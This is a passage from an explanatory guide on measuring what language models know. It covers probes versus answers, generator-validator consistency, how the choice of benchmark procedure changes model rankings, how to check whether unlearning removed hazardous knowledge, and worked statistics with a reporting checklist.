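One of their results does support the idea that the encoding tasks measure storage. Among models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but not recalled, and no more than 20% of those it hadn't encoded. But popular or easily guessed facts might produce a similar pattern. A more direct check would use passages about events after a model's training data ends. Any facts from these passages that the model appeared to have encoded would have to come from clues in the text.

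### What a probe learns from its training

A probe learns from answers labelled right and wrong, so it may pick up differences between them that have nothing to do with the fact. In the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, the right answers in the training data matched the reference wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from sampling at a high temperature. A probe could learn to score names in a standard form higher, which would help it on the test because the researchers added reference answers in that form. Training a second classifier on the answers without the questions would show how much this matters.

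Villuri, Shaik and Doboli ran this kind of check on a logic task in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026). Qwen3-0.6B had to say whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. It answered yes to all 1,200 questions, half of which had a false conclusion, so its accuracy was 50%.

A probe correctly ranked 96% of the pairs of valid and invalid conclusions. This measure is like *K*, except that it compares answers to different questions. Without the premises, which are needed to tell whether a conclusion follows, a probe still ranked 82% of the pairs correctly, so much of the signal came from how the conclusions were worded. When the invalid conclusions used the same words in different roles, the probe without premises fell to 59%, while the probe with premises got 92%. The model evidently did some of the logical inference, but less than the 96% suggests.

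The model's token probabilities also contained most of this information. Ranking the conclusions by the gap between the raw scores for "yes" and "no" ordered 89% of the pairs correctly without a probe. The model always answered yes because "yes" always scored higher, but the margin was usually larger when the conclusion was valid. Moving the cut-off between yes and no raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with eight billion parameters, the probe ranked 99% of the pairs correctly and the token scores ranked 98% correctly.

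Comparing a probe with the answers a model gives can therefore make ordinary answer bias look like hidden knowledge. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) makes this type of comparison, and its probes found the right option more often than the models chose it, for both model families and on all the benchmarks tested. Letter bias could explain some of this difference, and so could clues in the options that the probes learned during training.

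The results from Gekhman and colleagues are less open to this objection. *K* depends only on the order of the answers, so moving a cut-off can't change it, and the researchers compared the probe with both P(True) and answer probabilities. Villuri and colleagues also tested logic and simple mazes, so we can't infer the size of the gap for facts from their small gaps. The unresolved problem in the factual study is that the probe may have learned from its training data what a reference answer looks like.

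### Answers a model produces but does not recognise

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that models can also have the opposite gap, generating better work than they can understand, whereas people usually understand at least what they can produce. Its controlled experiments with text and images broadly support this idea, although the results varied between tasks. The experiments covered much more than factual recall.

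The figures from Gekhman and colleagues show a similar pattern for facts. In about 44% of their questions, at least one of the 1,000 sampled answers was right, but the probe ranked a right answer first in only 23.7% of all questions. So in roughly a fifth of the questions, the model produced a right answer at least once but the probe ranked a wrong one first. That is more than double the share of questions where the probe ranked a never-sampled answer first.

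The models may not have known all of those answers. As Gekhman and colleagues point out, one right answer in 1,000 attempts may well be a lucky guess. But the result does show that tests of recognition and free recall each find some right answers that the other misses, so the facts a model recognises aren't simply the ones it recalls plus a few more.

*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) offers a way to directly compare a model's ability to produce answers with its ability to recognise correct ones. The model first acts as the generator and produces an answer. The same model, given a second prompt, then acts as the validator and judges whether that answer is correct. In the simplest version, consistency is the share of its own answers that the model judges correct.

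This measure says little about accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and then checks its answers, with these invented results:

| | Accepts its answer | Rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 55 | 5 |
| Answer is wrong | 25 | 15 |

The model's consistency is 80%, because it accepts 80 of its 100 answers. It is right on 60 questions as a generator and on 70 as a validator. The five right answers it rejects are facts that it produces but does not recognise. A model that always answers yes, as Qwen3-0.6B did on the logic task, would have a consistency of 100% without checking anything. The paper avoids the weaknesses of the simple version by adding randomness to the generator or the validator.

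The validator judges only the answers that the generator wrote, so even the full table can't reveal facts that the model recognises but doesn't produce. To find those facts, the evaluator also has to give the validator the reference answers to the 40 questions that the model got wrong, mixed with plausible wrong answers. If the validator accepted 30 of the 40 reference answers but also 28 of 40 wrong ones, the 30 acceptances would be very weak evidence that the model knew the facts.

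## Choosing and reporting a procedure

Gu and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge scores and found large differences between scores for the same model. On a public leaderboard that used the cloze format, Llama 3 8B scored 60.2%, about level with Llama 2 13B at 59.4%. In Meta's documentation, where the models chose an answer letter, Llama 3 8B was 11 points ahead, at 78.6% against 67.6%. Neither pair is wrong, but readers need to know which procedure produced each one and whether it suits their question.

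### Comparing base models during training

Developers often train several small models on different collections of text, then train a large model on the collection that worked best. Candidate scoring suits these comparisons because small base models rarely write well-formed answers. But the evaluator still has to choose a format, a scoring rule and much else.

Qian, Samuel and colleagues at the University of Oslo compared these choices systematically in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026). They tested 26 models with two billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. The models differed only in their training text, which came either from web pages in the language or from machine translations of English. The researchers tested checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from 11 points in training, on 80 tasks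 in total.

They varied eight things: the number of solved examples, the number of prompts, the format, the correction for length or common phrases, the measure of success, the rescaling of scores, the way of averaging tasks and, for written answers, the decoding method. Nobody knows the true ranking of the models, so the researchers judged each setup by three criteria:

- **Steady improvement:** scores should rise as a model trains on more text. The measure is the rank correlation between the number of training tokens and the score, which is 1 if every checkpoint beats the one before.
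- **Distance from chance:** the best model should score well above random guessing, relative to the noise in the scores.
- **Stable rankings:** one checkpoint should rank the models in much the same order as the next. The researchers ignored the first half of training, when rankings change a lot.

The second criterion is

$$\text{distance from chance} = \frac{s_{\text{best}} - b}{\sigma}$$

where *s* is the best final score, *b* is the score expected from guessing, and σ is the standard deviation of a model's last five scores, averaged over the models. If the best model scores 40%, chance is 25% and σ is 1.5 points, the result is 10.

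For the third criterion, they used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. If *p* pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings and *r* pairs are in the opposite order, then

$$\tau = \frac{p - r}{p + r}$$

The researchers also used τ to show how much the setup matters, by comparing two rankings of the same six Norwegian models. One setup used the cloze format, raw log-likelihoods and accuracy. The other used answer letters, divided log-likelihoods by the number of characters, measured the probability of the right answer, and rescaled and averaged the tasks differently. The two rankings had a τ of −0.6, which means they agreed on the order of only three of the 15 pairs of models. The model trained on the web collection MADLAD-400 came first in one ranking and last in the other. Two models trained on machine-translated text moved from the bottom to the top.

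To find out which choices help, Qian and colleagues compared pairs of setups that differed in only one respect and counted how often each option did better on the three criteria. They repeated this with three larger models, which have seven to nine billion parameters:

| Option | Comparisons won, 2B models | Comparisons won, larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 93% | 63% |
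| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |
| Cloze format | 76% | 61% |
| Lettered format | 20% | 38% |
| A single prompt | 37% | 35% |

At both sizes, five solved examples worked better than none, several prompts worked better than one, and dividing by the number of characters was usually the best correction. Taking the mean over the prompts instead of the maximum made little difference.

Accuracy and the lettered answer format were more useful with larger models. A small model may raise the probability of the right answer from 5% to 20% during training and gain nothing in accuracy, because a wrong answer still has 25%. Larger models get enough questions right for accuracy to track their progress. They also handle letters better, and the lettered format won 71% of their comparisons on stable rankings, up from 33% with the small models. PMI scoring became less useful, winning 66% of the comparisons on distance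 from chance with the small models and 17% with the larger ones. Qian and colleagues treat these changes as suggestive because they had only three larger models.

The criteria probably favor the probability of the right answer as a measure. The study sets its chance level at zero, so any probability counts as above chance. The measure also ignores the wrong options, so a model that gets better at predicting Norwegian may give more probability to both right and wrong answers, and its score would rise steadily without its learning the facts. Taking the best of several prompts has a similar advantage, as the researchers point out, because the maximum exceeds the mean even when a model is guessing.

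For small base models, a reasonable procedure is therefore to use the cloze format with five solved examples and several prompts, divide each answer's score by its length in characters, and report accuracy alongside the probability of the right answer. The developer should fix this setup before seeing which training text scores best. For models of seven billion parameters or more, it is worth adding the lettered format and checking whether the ranking of training texts changes.

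### Predicting what users will be told

People usually ask a chatbot a question without listing possible answers, and they see only what the model writes. The relevant test is therefore to have the model answer freely. This shows what candidate scoring misses, such as refusals, wrong answers that nobody listed, and failures to produce a correct answer that the model scores above the other candidates.

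The test should use the same model version, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), temperature, reasoning setting and length limit as the product. If the product can search the web, the test should allow that too, although it then measures the whole product, not just the knowledge stored in the model's parameters. *Global PIQA* gives the kind of detail readers need, reporting that Gemini and Claude models could use up to 1,024 tokens for reasoning and that GPT-5.4 ran at its medium reasoning setting.

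Greedy decoding can misstate how often a product's users get the right answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time at the product's temperature. Greedy decoding may well produce the correct answer every time, which would count as a success even though four in ten users would get a different answer. Sampling several replies to each question at that temperature and averaging their grades estimates the success rate users would see.

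The test questions should also resemble what people ask. Even when the settings match closely, a model's accuracy on obscure trivia is weak evidence of how well it answers everyday questions about tax or medicine.

### Checking whether knowledge remains

Developers sometimes want to remove knowledge from a model, such as private details or information that could help someone build a weapon. Unlearning is further training that aims to do this and leave the rest of the model's knowledge intact. Researchers often check the result with WMDP, a benchmark of four-option questions on hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and computer security, and treat a score near chance (25%) as success.

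Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct and tested the results with both multiple-choice and open questions. Two methods reduced multiple-choice accuracy to almost the same level, 28% and 27%, but the open questions showed a difference that multiple choice missed. In open answers, the first model still conveyed the right answer to 2% of the questions and the second to 16%, compared with 70% before unlearning.

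The open questions also had a weakness, because a model that can't write a sentence will fail all of them, whatever it still knows. The first model did worse partly because unlearning had damaged its ability to write, and in one example it repeated a meaningless string. Its accuracy on MMLU was 46%, against 60% for the second model. Fan and colleagues therefore recommend also testing unrelated abilities in both formats.

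Refusals can also hide knowledge from an open test. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, trained Llama 3 8B to decline questions about 200 famous people. The average probability of the right answer fell from 46% to 19% on direct questions, but only from 71% to 67% on multiple-choice ones. The model had mostly learned to decline direct questions. On direct questions about facts it was supposed to keep, the average probability of the right answer also fell, from 59% to 31%.

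In a more recent case, *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that cut a model's compliance with hazardous open requests by 91.4%, while its accuracy on the computer-security part of WMDP fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The paper concludes that the method mainly taught the model to refuse.

*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) proposes using several formats to tell whether training has removed a fact from a model or only hidden it. A model that has lost the fact should give all the options about equal probability, while a model in which it is only hidden should still give the right option a higher probability. This reasoning works only if the options contain no clues to the answer, and the options in WMDP do contain clues.

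O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology part of the benchmark. Their unfiltered model scored about 50%, so its result alone was weak evidence of knowledge. They removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of 1,273, and made a separate set of 1,076 questions for the cloze format. They then compared filtering out hazardous text before pretraining with suppressing the knowledge afterwards. Suppression did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and filtering on the cloze ones, so which safeguard looked stronger depended on the format.

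A high score after unlearning doesn't always mean the method failed, either. *SHRED* (2026) compared WMDP with the collection of texts that researchers use to specify what a model should forget. The collection contained at least one longer keyword from the right answer for only 46.1% of the computer-security questions, and many of those matches were coincidental. A model could therefore forget everything in the collection and still answer many of the questions using what it learned from other sources.

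Some tests called generative don't have the model generate any text. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) used 50 open questions but measured the likelihood of the reference answers, which fell after unlearning. Because this measures specific wordings, it doesn't show what the model would write instead, or whether it would state the same claim in other words.

The number of answers matters as well. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured the best of *k* sampled answers, a version of pass@k that also allows partial credit. They used questions about invented authors, whose details a model can learn only from the researchers' own training text:

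| Model | Best of 1 answer | Best of 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the text | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Trained on the text, then unlearned (one method) | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Never trained on the text | 0.17 | 0.62 |

With a single answer, the unlearned model looked close to one that had never seen the text, but with 128 answers the gap was larger. Most of the unlearned model's 0.75 still isn't evidence of remaining knowledge, because the model that had never seen the text reached 0.62 by guessing (last row). Without that comparison, an evaluator would greatly overstate how much knowledge remained.

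A test can also supply the knowledge it is meant to measure. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions about invented authors and then tested it on questions about other invented authors. Its accuracy improved because the two sets of questions shared patterns, although the model had never seen any facts about the second group. Feng and colleagues conclude that current tests can both overstate and understate the success of unlearning. They recommend adding as little information as possible during a test and covering the ways people will use the model, including open-ended requests.

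### Why a failed test sets only a lower bound

Each test finds the facts that one prompt, format and number of attempts can bring out. Let *F*ₜ be the set of facts that test *t* finds, *N* the number of facts tested, and *K* the share of them that the model holds. If the right answers all come from stored knowledge, then

$$K \ge \frac{|F_1 \cup F_2 \cup \dots \cup F_m|}{N}$$

Another test can add facts to the total but can't remove any. If every test so far has found nothing, the formula implies only that *K* is at least zero. For example, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall many facts directly but could give them after some reasoning.

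The lower bound also depends on the model holding the items in *F*ₜ. Lucky guesses, clues in the options and facts supplied by the test all add items that it doesn't hold, so an evaluator has to correct for these before calling the bound reliable.

A model can also fail every sampled question by chance. If it fails all 300 open questions drawn at random from a larger set, its true success rate on that set could still be 1%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of failing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

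An evaluator can therefore report that a model performed no better on these tests than a similar model that never saw the material. Claiming that the knowledge is gone would require other evidence. O'Brien and colleagues have a stronger case than most that the knowledge is absent, because they filtered the training text and their filtered models also scored at chance in the cloze format. Even so, those models could use the missing facts when a prompt contained them.

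### A worked report

Suppose an evaluator gives an instruction-tuned model 400 four-option questions and it answers 248 correctly, or 62%. The questions are a sample of all those the evaluator might have asked, so the score has a standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{400}} = 0.024$$

The standard error is 2.4 points, so a 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either way, runs from 57% to 67%. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports WMDP results for a coding model in this form, with 78.1% ± 2.3 on 1,273 biology questions and 64.6% ± 4.5 on 408 chemistry questions.

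The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If the 400 questions were 100 facts, each worded four ways, and the model always got all four right or all four wrong, the standard error would be 4.9 points. The formula also accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. Gu and colleagues limit large benchmarks to 1,000 questions because differences in prompts usually matter more than the precision gained from a larger sample.

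Guessing alone would score 25%. To set chance to zero and a perfect score to one, the evaluator uses

$$r = \frac{p - b}{1 - b} = \frac{0.62 - 0.25}{0.75} = 0.49$$

where *b* is the chance level. The standard error has to be divided by 0.75 too, which gives 3.2 points. The 49% would be the share of answers the model knows if it guessed blindly on all the others. But a model that knew only 24% of the answers, and could rule out two wrong options on every other question, would also score 62% (24% plus half of 76%). The rescaled score makes tests with different numbers of options easier to compare, but it isn't a direct count of known facts.

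The evaluator then asks the same 400 questions without options, using the product's settings and one sampled reply each. The model answers 152 correctly, or 38%, also with a standard error of 2.4 points. The results for individual questions are:

| | Free answer right | Free answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice right | 140 | 108 | 248 |
| Multiple choice wrong | 12 | 140 | 152 |
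| Total | 152 | 248 | 400 |

The scores differ by 24 points. Because both tests used the same questions, the standard error of the difference depends on the 108 and 12 questions where the results disagree:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(108 + 12) - \frac{(108 - 12)^2}{n}} = 0.025$$

This gives an interval of about 19 to 29 points. Treating the two tests as unrelated samples would give a larger standard error of 3.4 points.

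Blind guessing would produce about 62 right choices on the 248 questions where the free answer was wrong, but the model made 108, so guessing can't explain the whole difference. The other 46 may reflect facts the model recognises, wrong options it could rule out, or clues in the wording. Running the test again with the options but no questions would show how much the clues could contribute.

The evaluator can conclude that users who ask questions like these once will get a correct answer about 38% of the time. The model also has some information that it doesn't use in its free answers, unless clues account for the extra right choices. The evaluator can't conclude that the model knows 62% of the answers, or that it doesn't know the 140 it missed both times. Reasoning, another wording or more attempts might bring out some of those 140 answers.

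### What to report

1. **The purpose:** say whether the test compares models, predicts what users will see or looks for remaining knowledge.
2. **The model:** give the exact version, and say whether it is a base or instruction-tuned model. Include the system prompt, reasoning setting and any tools.
3. **The questions:** give their source and number, any filtering, and whether the model may have seen them in training.
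4. **The prompts:** publish them in full with the solved examples, and give the mean and spread over several wordings.
5. **The method:** for candidate scoring, name the format and scoring rule. For free answers, give the temperature, length limit and number of replies per question.
6. **The grading:** name the rule or judge model, its error rates on a sample graded by people, and the number of refusals.
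7. **The result:** give the raw score, chance level and standard error. When two tests share questions, compare them question by question.
8. **The controls:** include the score from the options alone or from always giving the most common answer. For unlearning, add a model that never saw the material and tests of unrelated abilities.
9. **The data:** save every reply and every option's score, so that others can grade them again under a different rule.
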